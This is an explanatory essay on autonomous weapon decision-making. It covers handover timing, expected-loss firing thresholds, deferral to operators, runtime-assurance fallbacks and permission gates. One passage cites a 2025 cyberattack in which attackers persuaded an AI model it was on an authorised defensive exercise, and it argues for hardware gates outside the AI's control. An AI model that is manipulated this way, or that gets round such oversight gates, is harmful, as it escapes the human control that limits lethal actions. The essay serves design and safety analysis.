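A weapon that asks its operator for a decision may receive no answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in office software. For more than six months, software assistants at a research institute of the University of Southern California rescheduled meetings and ordered lunches for their users. An early version waited indefinitely for its user's answer, so colleagues sat in meeting rooms waiting for someone who never came. The developers then gave users five minutes to reply. When one user missed the limit, the assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research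 meeting.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers that can include taking control back. Simple strategies are to decide alone, to ask and wait indefinitely, or to ask and take control back at some time T. To find the best T, let Qₚ be the expected quality of the person's decision, Qₘ that of the machine's, and W(t) the total cost of having delayed until time t. Let p(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(t) the chance that none has arrived by then. The expected value of waiting until T is

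V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Qₚ − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Qₘ − W(T)]

The integral covers replies that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case in which the machine has to decide. If the two qualities stay constant, the effect of waiting slightly longer is

V′(T) = p(T)(Qₚ − Qₘ) − S(T)W′(T)

Dividing by S(T) turns p(T) into h(T), the chance per second of a reply given that none has come yet. Waiting longer is therefore worthwhile as long as

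h(t)(Qₚ − Qₘ) > W′(t)

The left side is the chance of a reply in the next second multiplied by how much better the person's decision would be. The right side is how much that second of delay would worsen the outcome.

If replies take 20 seconds on average and are equally likely to come at any moment, h is 1/20, or 0.05 per second. If the person's decision is worth ten points more than the machine's, waiting pays until delay costs 0.5 points per second. Suppose that the total cost of delay is 0.01t², because a threat becomes more dangerous as it gets closer. The cost then rises at 0.02t per second and reaches 0.5 after 25 seconds. Other time limits do worse:

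| Time limit | Chance of a reply by then | Average gain over letting the machine decide at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 22% | 2.0 |
| 25 s | 71% | 4.3 |
| 60 s | 95% | 3.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 2.0 |

A limit of five seconds is no better here than waiting forever, because it throws away most of the replies.

The rule depends heavily on Qₚ − Qₘ. If the operator sees only the machine's own faulty picture, the difference may be close to zero, in which case even a short wait is not worthwhile. The gain also disappears if the operator approves whatever the machine recommends because of automation bias, however quickly they reply.

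The chance of a reply also changes during the wait. People need a few seconds to read the request before they can answer, so software that applied the rule moment by moment would give up at once. It should instead compare the total value of different time limits. Later, silence becomes evidence that no reply is coming. Say the link had a 20% chance of being dead from the start. After 40 seconds without an answer, that chance has risen to 65%, and the loss from delay at which the machine should stop waiting has fallen from 0.4 points per second to less than 0.18.

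An operator takes longer to answer each request when several arrive at once, as Scerri and colleagues point out. If jamming affects ten drones that share an operator, and each decision takes 20 seconds, the last drone waits 200 seconds. A time limit that suits one drone could expire for most of a swarm before the operator has looked at them.

A machine can also sometimes gain time by delaying a decision. The office assistants could postpone a meeting while they waited for an answer, and a drone could circle outside a defended area. In the model that Scerri and colleagues used, postponement was most valuable when the chance of a reply was moderate. If a reply is very unlikely, the extra time is probably wasted, and if it is very likely, it will come soon anyway. The drawbacks of postponing also add up. One assistant delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

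### What happens when time runs out

Designers can make the weapon withhold fire when the time limit expires. Qₘ in the formula is the quality of whatever the machine does at that point. The weapon can also withhold fire during the wait, since it can still attack later if the operator approves in time, but it can't undo a shot. Under this arrangement, the weapon doesn't fire if the operator doesn't respond, which is the opposite of the command by negation that Gettysburg's strike group used.

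Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid particular actions. Their software chose any plan that was certain to avoid a forbidden action over any plan that risked it, even if the risky plan had a much higher estimated average quality. A force could use a similar constraint to rule out firing after an unanswered request, instead of relying on a quality estimate that the loss of coverage may have distorted.

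But stopping isn't always the right default. The assistant that cancelled the research meeting was wrong to stop it. Holding back can also get people killed, as it did on USS Stark, so the default should depend on how the harm from a missed attacker compares with the harm from a wrong shot.

### What makes a takeover workable

An early warning gives the operator more time to respond. In the earlier truck example, the radius of the area to search more than quadrupled between ten and 30 seconds after the last measurement. An alert at ten seconds instead of 30 gives the operator 20 more seconds to find another source, while the search area is still fairly small. To avoid a flood of alarms, the software could first notify the operator that coverage is shrinking and prompt for a decision only if the problem continues. The driving studies suggest using sound or vibration, since people respond more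 slowly to a message that appears only on a screen.

The display should show where the system's information is missing or out of date. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A coasting track with a sharp icon and an old "hostile" label similarly hides a failure. A better display would draw the track's growing area of uncertainty, give the time since the last measurement and the last confirmed identity, and shade the regions that no sensor currently observes, so that operators don't mistake them for empty sky.

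Before anything fails, the crew should also open and test a line to an independent source, such as air traffic control, because finding a frequency could use up most of a 30-second window. Asking the operator for a judgement before showing the machine's recommendation may also help. This takes a few seconds but makes the two assessments more likely to be independent.

Practice improves both speed and judgement. Drivers took over faster on their second attempt, and in the aircraft experiment the people who were better at the task paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator time if that was impractical. An air-defence crew could do this by identifying aircraft with the automatic classification switched off, or by running exercises in which IFF fails without warning.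 No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so crews also need general methods, such as checking when each track was last updated and asking what else could explain a missing reply. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never get to practise on a real failure.

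## How should the choice between firing, withholding fire and handing over be made?

Decision theory compares the harm from a wrong shot with the harm from a missed attacker by assigning a number to each mistake and multiplying it by its probability. The preferred action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

The model below is deliberately simple, and its penalties for bad outcomes are illustrative. It covers only attacks that the law permits. If the laws of war forbid an attack, for example because of doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the force may not fire, whatever the penalties add up to.

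### A loss model for one decision

Suppose an air-defence system detects an approaching aircraft that is either friendly or about to attack, and let p be the probability that it is hostile. Shooting down a friendly aircraft loses 100 points, letting an attacker through loses 40, and correct decisions lose none.

| Action | Loss if hostile | Loss if friendly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − p) |
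| Withhold fire | 40 | 0 | 40p |

Firing has the lower expected loss only when p is above 100/140, or about 0.71. Losses of 10 and 4 would give the same threshold, because only their ratio matters.

At p = 0.90, the expected loss is 10 for firing and 36 for withholding, so the system should fire. Suppose the radar then fails for half a minute while a second aircraft passes close by, and the probability falls to 0.65, as it did for the two vehicles in the earlier tracking example. The expected loss is now 35 for firing and 26 for withholding. The gap in coverage has reversed the decision even though the aircraft has done nothing different, and software that kept the old value of 0.90 would still fire.

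### Why strong evidence may not be enough

The probability that an aircraft is hostile depends on the sensor evidence and on how common hostile aircraft are. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, works through a hypothetical system with four sources: IFF, visual observation, a data network, and equipment that recognises aircraft without their cooperation. Ralston made up error rates for each source. For example, he assumed that 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones failed to return an IFF reply, so a missing reply was 2.25 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one (0.9/0.4).

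If the sources err independently, these ratios multiply. When all four of Ralston's sources indicated a hostile aircraft, the combined ratio was 270 to 1. But if only one aircraft in 100 is hostile, the odds that the aircraft is hostile are 270 to 99, a probability of 73%. The losses Ralston assumed in effect required more than 90%, so the policy with the lowest expected loss was never to declare any aircraft hostile. He noted that friendly aircraft could outnumber hostile ones by this much after several days of a successful air campaign.

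When one aircraft in ten was hostile, the policy with the lowest loss declared 13% of hostile aircraft and only 0.06% of friendly ones hostile. It classed another 65% of the hostile aircraft as "unknown, assume enemy", which would not normally lead straight to an attack. A system can therefore treat an aircraft as suspicious, and keep sensors and people focused on it, without firing.

When Ralston added three more mediocre sources to a system set to catch half of all hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft that it declared hostile fell from about 1% to 0.2%. A weapon that lost those three sources in mid-mission would have to accept about five times as many friendly aircraft wrongly declared hostile, or catch fewer hostile aircraft. The benefit depends on the sources being independent, and Ralston warned that a data network may just pass on an earlier reading from a similar sensor.

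### Handing over as a third option

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out C. K. Chow's optimal rule for when a machine should decline to answer. If every error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the machine should answer only when the probability of its most likely answer is above 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the machine answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. The machine gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the estimate has to be accurate only near the thresholds.

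The range of probabilities over which a weapon should hand over is lopsided because wrongly firing and wrongly withholding fire carry different losses. If handing over always carried a loss of 10 points, the weapon in the loss model would withhold fire when the probability that firing is correct was below 0.25, fire when it was above 0.90, and hand over in between. If handing over carried a loss of more than about 28.6 points, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of the other two options has an expected loss of at most that much, reached at the 0.71 threshold.

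A low top probability is only one reason to decline to classify an input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which fit two labels about equally well, from novel inputs, which are unlike the training data. Chow's rule, which tests the top probability, catches only the ambiguous ones, so a weapon needs a separate check for novel inputs.

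Chow's rule also assumes a fixed penalty for declining, but the penalty for handing over depends on who then makes the decision. Since about 2018, researchers have studied this problem as "learning to defer". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the machine hands over when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer.

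Take an aircraft with p = 0.85 and an operator who is wrong 10% of the time, whether the aircraft is hostile or friendly. If the operator answers in time, the expected loss is

0.85 × 0.1 × 40 + 0.15 × 0.1 × 100 = 4.9

Firing at once has an expected loss of 15, so a timely answer is much better. But if the weapon withholds fire while it waits and the answer comes too late, the expected loss is 34. Handing over therefore wins only if the chance of a late answer, q, satisfies

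4.9(1 − q) + 34q < 15

which means that q must be below about 35%. If replies take 20 seconds on average and are equally likely to come at any moment, as in the earlier waiting example, the operator needs a window of at least 21 seconds.

The standard deferral rule counts all errors equally, which would be a poor way to train a weapon. At p = 0.92, it would have the machine decide alone, because the operator is right only 90% of the time. But firing would have an expected loss of 8, compared with about 4.5 for a timely answer from the operator, who would catch most of the most harmful mistakes. If a timely answer is guaranteed, handing over is best when p is between 0.22 and 0.96. Above 0.96, the probability would stay above the firing threshold even if the operator answered "friendly", so under this model asking would not change the decision. A force might still want the operator to have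 a veto, since people can object to an attack for reasons other than the target's identity.

### Tired and busy operators

An operator's error rate varies. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If tiredness doubled the error rate of the operator in the example to 20%, the expected loss from a timely answer would be 9.8, and the highest acceptable chance of a late answer would fall from 35% to 21%.

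Mou and colleagues built software that tracks whether a person's recent answers were right and hands that person fewer decisions when their accuracy falls. In three tasks with simulated experts, it did better than software that ignored changes over time. But someone has to establish which answers were right, and an air-defence crew may not find out for days what it fired at or let through.

The operator may also be busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that pass questions to a limited number of experts. It shows that a system should hand over a case only if the expected loss from its own error exceeds the total loss from handing over, including the delay this adds to the queue.

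Suppose an operator handles one request every 20 seconds, and each unfinished request adds a penalty of 3 points per 20 seconds. If no more requests arrive, the first adds 3 points, the second 6, the third 9 and the fourth 12. At p = 0.85, a timely answer saves 10.1 points compared with firing at once, so only the first three requests are worth sending.

Taken literally, this would have the weapon fire at the fourth aircraft because its operator was busy, and an enemy could keep the operator busy with decoys. A force can prevent this by requiring approval for every shot, but that raises the expected loss for the fourth aircraft from 15 to 34. Adding operators or grouping related tracks into one request would reduce the problem without giving the weapon more freedom.

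Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that matters for any newly deployed system. Their system gets feedback on its accuracy only in the cases it hands over, so if it starts out overconfident, it may stop handing cases over and never get the feedback needed to correct it. Their algorithm therefore assumes that the system is less accurate than the results so far suggest, and relaxes this assumption as experts check more answers. A weapon moved to a new region could similarly hand over more often at first.

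### An operator with the same feed

The expected loss falls from 15 to 4.9 entirely because the operator has information that the machine lacks. An operator who has only the machine's feed will at best make the same decision to fire, with the same expected loss of 15, and the delay may raise that loss to 34.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of a new signal by how much it could reduce the expected loss of someone who already has other information. A second copy of the same radar picture has no value by this measure, however good the radar is. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise finds that AI models improve people's decisions more when they supply information the people lack.

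Shared evidence can also make decisions worse, because people tend to count it twice. Suppose hostile and friendly aircraft are equally common, and a radar picture makes one aircraft 65% likely to be hostile. The operator reaches 65% from the picture, then sees that the machine's estimate from the same picture is also 65% and treats this as independent confirmation. Multiplying the two odds, 1.86 × 1.86, gives about 3.4 to 1, or 78%. That is above the threshold for firing, although the evidence still supports only 65%.

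Amin and colleagues find that when the overlap is large enough, it is always better for either the person or the AI to decide alone than for the person to decide with the AI's advice. Their result assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap. A display that lists the sensors behind each recommendation might help people do so.

### The value of waiting for another look

So far the decision has happened at a single moment, but a weapon can often wait and look again. The usual way to model this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The true state, such as the aircraft's identity and distance, is partly hidden. At each step the system chooses an action, receives an observation and updates its belief. For the loss model, the lowest expected loss is

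V(p) = min{100(1 − p), 40p, w + Σ P(o)V′(pₒ)}

The first two terms are the losses from firing now and from giving up the chance to fire. The third is the loss from waiting, where w is the loss caused by the delay itself, P(o) is the probability of observation o, pₒ is the belief after that observation, and V′ is the lowest expected loss at the next step.

If p is 0.65 and the system can take one more look with a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the result will be "hostile" 62% of the time. That result raises p to 0.94, and the system fires. A "friendly" result lowers p to 0.17, and the system withholds fire. The look reduces the expected loss from 26 to 6.1, so it is worth up to 19.9 points. At p = 0.90, the same look is worth only 5.4 points. At p = 0.97, a look with a sensor that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because p would still be 0.89 after a "friendly" result and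 the system would still fire.

Waiting may also use up the last chance to fire. At 0.90, losing that chance would raise the expected loss from 10 to 36, so another look is worthwhile only if the probability of losing it is below 17%. At 0.65, losing it does not raise the expected loss, because withholding was already the better choice. Uncertainty is therefore usually a reason to look again, provided another look is possible. If jamming is likely to continue until the aircraft arrives, waiting takes time without providing new evidence.

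Using a sensor can itself increase the risk of loss. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, use a test problem in which a base must identify an approaching aircraft. An active sensor is right 90% of the time and a passive one 80%. But the active sensor has a 95% chance of making the base more visible at each step, compared with 10% for the passive one, and a hostile aircraft is more likely to destroy a more visible base. With the values from the loss model and p at 0.65, a passive look would reduce the expected loss to 12.2 and an active look would reduce it to 6.1, before accounting for exposure. The active sensor is therefore better than the passive one only if its extra exposure adds less than 6.1 points to the expected loss.

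*Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, a 2017 paper on planning, includes a similar problem involving submarines. Using active sonar alerts the enemy submarine, which cuts the chance of a hit to 60%. The best strategy still uses the sonar, but earlier planning methods had trouble finding it.

In the test problem, the base loses 100 points if an attacker destroys it and 30 if it shoots down a friendly aircraft, and it gains 20 for destroying an attacker. Missing an attacker is therefore a worse mistake than shooting down a friendly aircraft, the reverse of the loss model. At the last moment before the aircraft arrives, firing is better whenever p is above a threshold between 0.26 and 0.40, depending on how visible the base is. Both models use the same method, so the difference between these thresholds and the loss model's 0.71 comes from value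 judgements and assumptions about the threat.

POMDPs are also hard to solve exactly. Brice and colleagues tested their software on versions of the aircraft problem with three possible starting situations. It took 271 seconds to solve one small version for six steps, and after an hour it still had not solved several others for five steps. A weapon with half a minute to decide would need a plan that engineers had computed beforehand or an approximation.

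### When the probability is unreliable

All of these calculations depend on p being about right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class of object can do better. Separate thresholds help if engineers can measure the errors in advance, but they are much less useful against a new kind of spoofing.

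A range can describe the evidence more accurately than a single number in such cases. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification should convey ignorance and ambiguity to its users, as well as uncertainty. A belief model of this kind can leave some of its weight uncommitted. It might assign 0.55 to "hostile", 0.05 to "friendly" and 0.40 to "can't tell", so the probability that the aircraft is hostile could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95.

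This range includes the threshold of 0.71, so expected loss alone doesn't determine the choice. Two well-known rules for such cases lead to different choices. The statistician Abraham Wald's rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Leonard Savage's is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best action for the true probability.

| Action | Loss at p = 0.55 | Loss at p = 0.95 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
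|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 45 | 5 | 45 | 23 |
| Withhold fire | 22 | 38 | 38 | 33 |

Minimising the worst loss favours withholding, by 38 to 45. Minimising the worst regret favours firing, by 23 to 33.

The main argument for the worst-loss rule is that an enemy may be choosing the conditions. The effects of bad weather may average out over many engagements, but a spoofer will look for the case in which the weapon does worst. However, an enemy can also exploit the rule. If jamming widened the range to the full 0 to 1, the worst losses would be 100 for firing and 40 for withholding. The weapon would then always withhold, and any attacker that could blind it completely would get through.

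Supporters of the regret rule can reply that some of the loss is unavoidable. At p = 0.55, even the better action has an expected loss of 22, so it seems unfair to count all 45 points against firing. But in a choice between two actions like this one, the regret rule gives the same answer as treating the midpoint of the range as the true probability. Here the midpoint is 0.75, just above the threshold. The system therefore acts on a single probability, although it reported a range because it had no good basis for choosing one.

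Adding an option can also change how the regret rule ranks the existing ones. If the software counts a timely answer from the operator as an option, the worst regret becomes 38 for firing and 34 for withholding, so withholding now ranks above firing. The software would therefore rank the two differently if it failed to detect that the link to its operator was dead.

Firing can't be undone, which is a strong argument for withholding fire early in an engagement, because the full 40 points for a missed attacker apply only once it is too late to fire. The argument is weaker at the last moment, because deaths on a ship that failed to defend itself can't be undone either.

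Brice and colleagues show that when the true model is unknown, choosing at random between actions can give a better guarantee than always taking the same one. In this example, firing with a probability of two in seven limits the worst expected loss to 28.6, compared with 38 for always withholding fire. But the guarantee covers only the average loss, and a commander would struggle to justify a death that depended on a random number.

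Neither rule seems reliable enough to use everywhere. When they disagree, taking another look, calling an independent source or handing over to someone with access to one is usually better than choosing between them. If none of these is possible, withholding fire seems the better default while there is still time to fire later. It also seems better when a wrong shot could hit an airliner and an attacker that got through would hit only equipment. The case for firing is strongest when there is no time left to wait, many lives depend on stopping the attack, and friendly or civilian aircraft are unlikely to be nearby.

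### Can anyone put these harms on one scale?

A more basic objection is that there is no agreed scale for comparing a dead friendly pilot with a damaged ship or a bus full of civilians. Ralston accepted that his costs were "subjective judgments on the part of command authorities". *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008), on automatic target recognition, also describes the costs of mislabelling targets as difficult to quantify.

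Any firing threshold implies a comparison between the harm of a wrong shot and the harm of a missed attacker. A force that fires only when it is more than 90% sure the target is an attacker is acting as if a wrong shot were nine times as bad as a missed attacker, whether or not anyone has written this down. Stating the ratio lets commanders, lawyers and the public argue about it. But the fact that a threshold implies a ratio doesn't prove that the comparison is legitimate. Someone who thinks that killing a bystander is a different kind of wrong from failing to stop an attack can reject the ratio and want a firm prohibition instead.

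Two commanders can also make the same choice while disagreeing about how much worse a wrong shot is than a missed attacker. If one considers it twice as bad and the other eight times as bad, both would fire at p = 0.90, where firing has the lower expected loss as long as a wrong shot is less than nine times as bad. Both would withhold fire at 0.65, where the threshold is about 1.9. At 0.85 the threshold is about 5.7, so the first would fire and the second would withhold.

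A force could instead limit the error rates, without assigning an explicit penalty to each error. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, limited both errors and how often the system could decline to answer, then looked for the settings that identified the most targets correctly. Ralston tried limits of 1% each on friendly aircraft declared hostile and hostile aircraft declared friendly. His system could meet both limits even with mediocre sensors, but it often gave no answer.

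Setting a limit on the rate of wrong declarations is also a value judgement, and even a low limit can allow many mistakes. If a system had assessed each of the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war once, a 1% limit would have allowed about 410 wrong declarations.

Giving every wrong shot the same harm value also ignores who would be harmed. A military crew has accepted some risk, but airline passengers have not, and there may be many more of them. If a force raised the value from 100 to 400 for shots that might hit an airliner, the firing threshold would rise from 0.71 to 0.91. The software would need data showing that airliners use the area, and commanders would need to have set the higher value before the mission, since nobody could work it out in the minute before a shot.

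## How can a safe fallback, and a safe return from it, be built in?

Rules about when to fire or wait are useful only if something on board still enforces them after the sensors fail. Aircraft designers face a similar problem with control software that is too complex to prove safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of about one in a billion. Test flights alone can't demonstrate that, since a billion flight hours is over 100,000 years of continuous flying.

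### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a controller that they can't fully verify. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the vehicle, and a monitor switches to a much simpler, verified controller when continuing would threaten safety. The complex controller can be a neural network or a person, because the monitor checks only the vehicle's state and the next command. Engineers can therefore update the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

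The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still reach a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it is already too late to brake. If the simple controller's only action is to brake, the monitor must keep the car in states where

d − e > vτ + v²/2a

Here d is the measured distance to the wall, e is the margin for error in that measurement, v is the speed, τ is the time the monitor takes to act, and a is the braking deceleration. At 100 miles per hour, with braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs about 134 metres to stop. With a one-metre margin for error, the monitor must brake at 135 metres. If fog increases the margin to 50 metres, the monitor must brake at 184 metres. A system that is losing sensor coverage should therefore fall back earlier than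 one with good coverage. If measurements stop altogether, the error will grow until the monitor has to switch to the fallback.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle behaves very differently from the equations that model it, as the car would on ice. They also say that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

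The best-documented military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014 to keep pilots from flying into the ground. Here the pilot is the complex controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether it is about to hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it.

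In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times, but the student did not respond. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Handing control back to the student would have been useless because the student was unconscious.

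Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many when announcing that Israel would install it on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy plans to fit the system to its carrier-based Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week (2026).

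The number of saves depends partly on who counts them. For the F-22, which uses a different version of the software, the Air Force Safety Center credits it with three saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one as confirmed, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary activations.

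The Air Force required the software to avoid unnecessary activations. According to Air Combat Command, it should take over only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground, but this doesn't show how often the software meets the requirement. Flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to the laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves can't confirm its figure.

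### Why weapons are harder

Auto GCAS solves an unusually easy problem. The ground is fixed, undisguised and already mapped, and pulling up is almost always safe. An unnecessary recovery usually wastes only a few seconds.

A fallback that relies on a bad sensor can be worse than none. In 2018 and 2019, automatic software meant to correct the Boeing 737 MAX's handling repeatedly pushed down the noses of two airliners because of false readings from a single sensor. The pilots couldn't overcome it in time, and the crashes killed 346 people. A weapon's fallback often depends on sensors that have just failed. Returning home requires navigation, as the disputed loss of the RQ-170 in Iran illustrates, and diving into an empty field requires a way to tell that the field is empty.

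What counts as safe also depends on who is nearby. A munition that aborts over open desert can crash there, but crashing in a town could kill people. Withholding fire can also kill people, as it did on USS Stark. Software can check a condition like "stay above the terrain", but "don't attack friendly aircraft" is much harder to check because the system may no longer be able to identify the aircraft.

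A monitor can check indirect measures, such as the time since the last confirmed identification, whether the track has passed close to another one, and whether the navigation error could put the weapon outside its permitted area. These checks are useful, but passing them doesn't establish that the target is hostile.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most research on runtime assurance has focused on protecting the vehicle itself. It proposes a monitor that also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For a drone, that could mean turning back while it still has enough fuel to get home without satellite navigation, which may require a longer route.

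Some weapon actions also have a point after which no fallback works. For example, a munition diving at 80 metres per second, 60 degrees below the horizontal, might be able to pull out at three times the acceleration of gravity. The pull-out takes about 110 metres of height, and a half-second delay adds another 35. Below about 145 metres, which the munition reaches two seconds before impact, it will hit the ground whatever the monitor does. If smoke hides the target at that point, only the place of impact can still be changed. The monitor therefore has to make its last check on the target above that height.

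### Permissions that shrink in steps

A single switch between "full autonomy" and "off" would waste much of what a partly blinded weapon can still do. The permission state can instead grant each kind of action separately, according to the evidence that the action needs. One possible scheme looks like this:

| Evidence lost | The weapon may still | It may no longer |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Navigate, observe, track, return | Do anything that needs fresh approval |
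| Satellite navigation | Observe, track, hold a heading | Engage near a boundary drawn on a map |
| IFF | Navigate, observe, track | Engage aircraft that it can't identify another way |
| Camera | Navigate, relay data, return | Choose or engage targets by appearance |

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued for an approach like this in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He calls the remaining permissions a "degraded-mode floor" and says a force should design it before the mission. The floor is also part of his answer to the objection that an enemy could gain a sanctuary simply by jamming. Some kinds of target might stay eligible if several independent onboard sensors agree, while others would need fresh confirmation from outside.

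In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that the mechanism enforcing these permissions should sit outside the AI, preferably anchored in hardware that the AI doesn't control. He cites a 2025 cyberattack in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. A separate gate would be harder to manipulate this way. Before a high-stakes action, it would pause for a fixed time and abort the action if authorisation didn't arrive. Low-stakes, reversible actions such as repositioning could go ahead without approval.

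This is close to the Simplex idea of a simple, trusted monitor and has the same weakness. Putting the gate outside the AI protects it from the AI's bad reasoning but not from bad data. If a spoofer has moved the weapon's apparent position by a kilometre, even a perfectly secure gate that relies on the same position data will approve an attack in the wrong place. The gate needs at least one source of evidence independent of the AI's sensors.

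### Slow recovery

The software has to determine when to restore a permission as well as when to remove it. Jammed links cut in and out, and smoke clears for a moment before closing again. If one good reading restores full permission, the weapon may switch repeatedly between being allowed to fire and not, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". An enemy could cause this deliberately and choose when the weapon was free to act.

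His rule is "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Thermostats use the same principle, called hysteresis, when they turn the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that it doesn't keep switching.

Suppose a system reports its confidence in a target's identity once a second. The first rule below allows an engagement whenever confidence is at least 0.80. The second removes permission as soon as confidence falls below 0.80, but restores it only after three consecutive readings of at least 0.85.

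| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Single threshold | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow recovery | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The single threshold switches permission four times, compared with twice for the slow rule. At second 3, the single threshold would have let the weapon fire after one good reading between two bad ones. However, the slow rule restores permission at second 8 instead of second 5. That delay hardly matters for a drone circling a road, but it is more than a third of the time available to a ship's gun facing a missile eight seconds away. Oktenli accepts that different weapons need different recovery rules.

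Requiring several passing readings in a row can help a lot when errors are random. Suppose a damaged sensor still produces a reading of at least 0.85 one time in five. A rule that needs one such reading will wrongly restore permission after five readings on average, while a rule that needs three in a row will take 155. For a repaired sensor that passes 90% of the time, the averages are 1.1 and 3.7 readings. The three-reading rule therefore makes a wrong recovery take about 30 times as long, but delays a correct one by fewer than three readings on average.

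Persistence alone isn't enough against deliberate interference, because a spoofer who can fake one good reading can probably fake three. Oktenli suggests combining it with independent corroboration or fresh input from an operator, depending on the mission. An enemy can also exploit the slowness of the three-in-a-row rule. A jammer that spoils every third reading would stop the rule from ever restoring permission, while the single threshold would allow firing two-thirds of the time. An operator's confirmation, or a sensor that the jammer can't affect, would give the weapon another way to regain permission.

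Oktenli also wants each restored permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation solution or the software version changes before the weapon fires, the old authorisation should not carry over automatically. In the earlier case of two vehicles whose tracks may have swapped during an outage, approval to attack the first would lapse because the software could no longer distinguish it from the second. But his list of relevant changes includes the sensor frame, and a camera produces many frames a second. If every new frame cancelled an operator's approval, no approval would last long enough to use. Designers would have to specify which changes cancel an approval and let software recheck the rest.

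### What the simulations found

The evidence for this kind of permission control comes almost entirely from software. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) describes a simulated drone with four levels of authority. The simulation ran in a web browser, updated 100 times a second, and covered five scenarios that included false satellite signals, lost radio contact, conflicting sensors and several failures together. Over 250 runs, the software detected a collapse in sensor trust in under 200 milliseconds and changed authority level in about 150 milliseconds. These times come from the simulation's clock, and real sensors and processors could be slower.

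Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) describes a separate program that decides how a locked-out system regains its authority. The program computes a recovery score from the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the system's log, the operator's confirmation, whether anomalies have cleared, and how long the lockout has lasted. The score determines which of four re-entry phases applies. Oktenli ran more than 27,000 randomised trials, but lists testing on real hardware and a proof that nothing can bypass the program among the remaining gaps.

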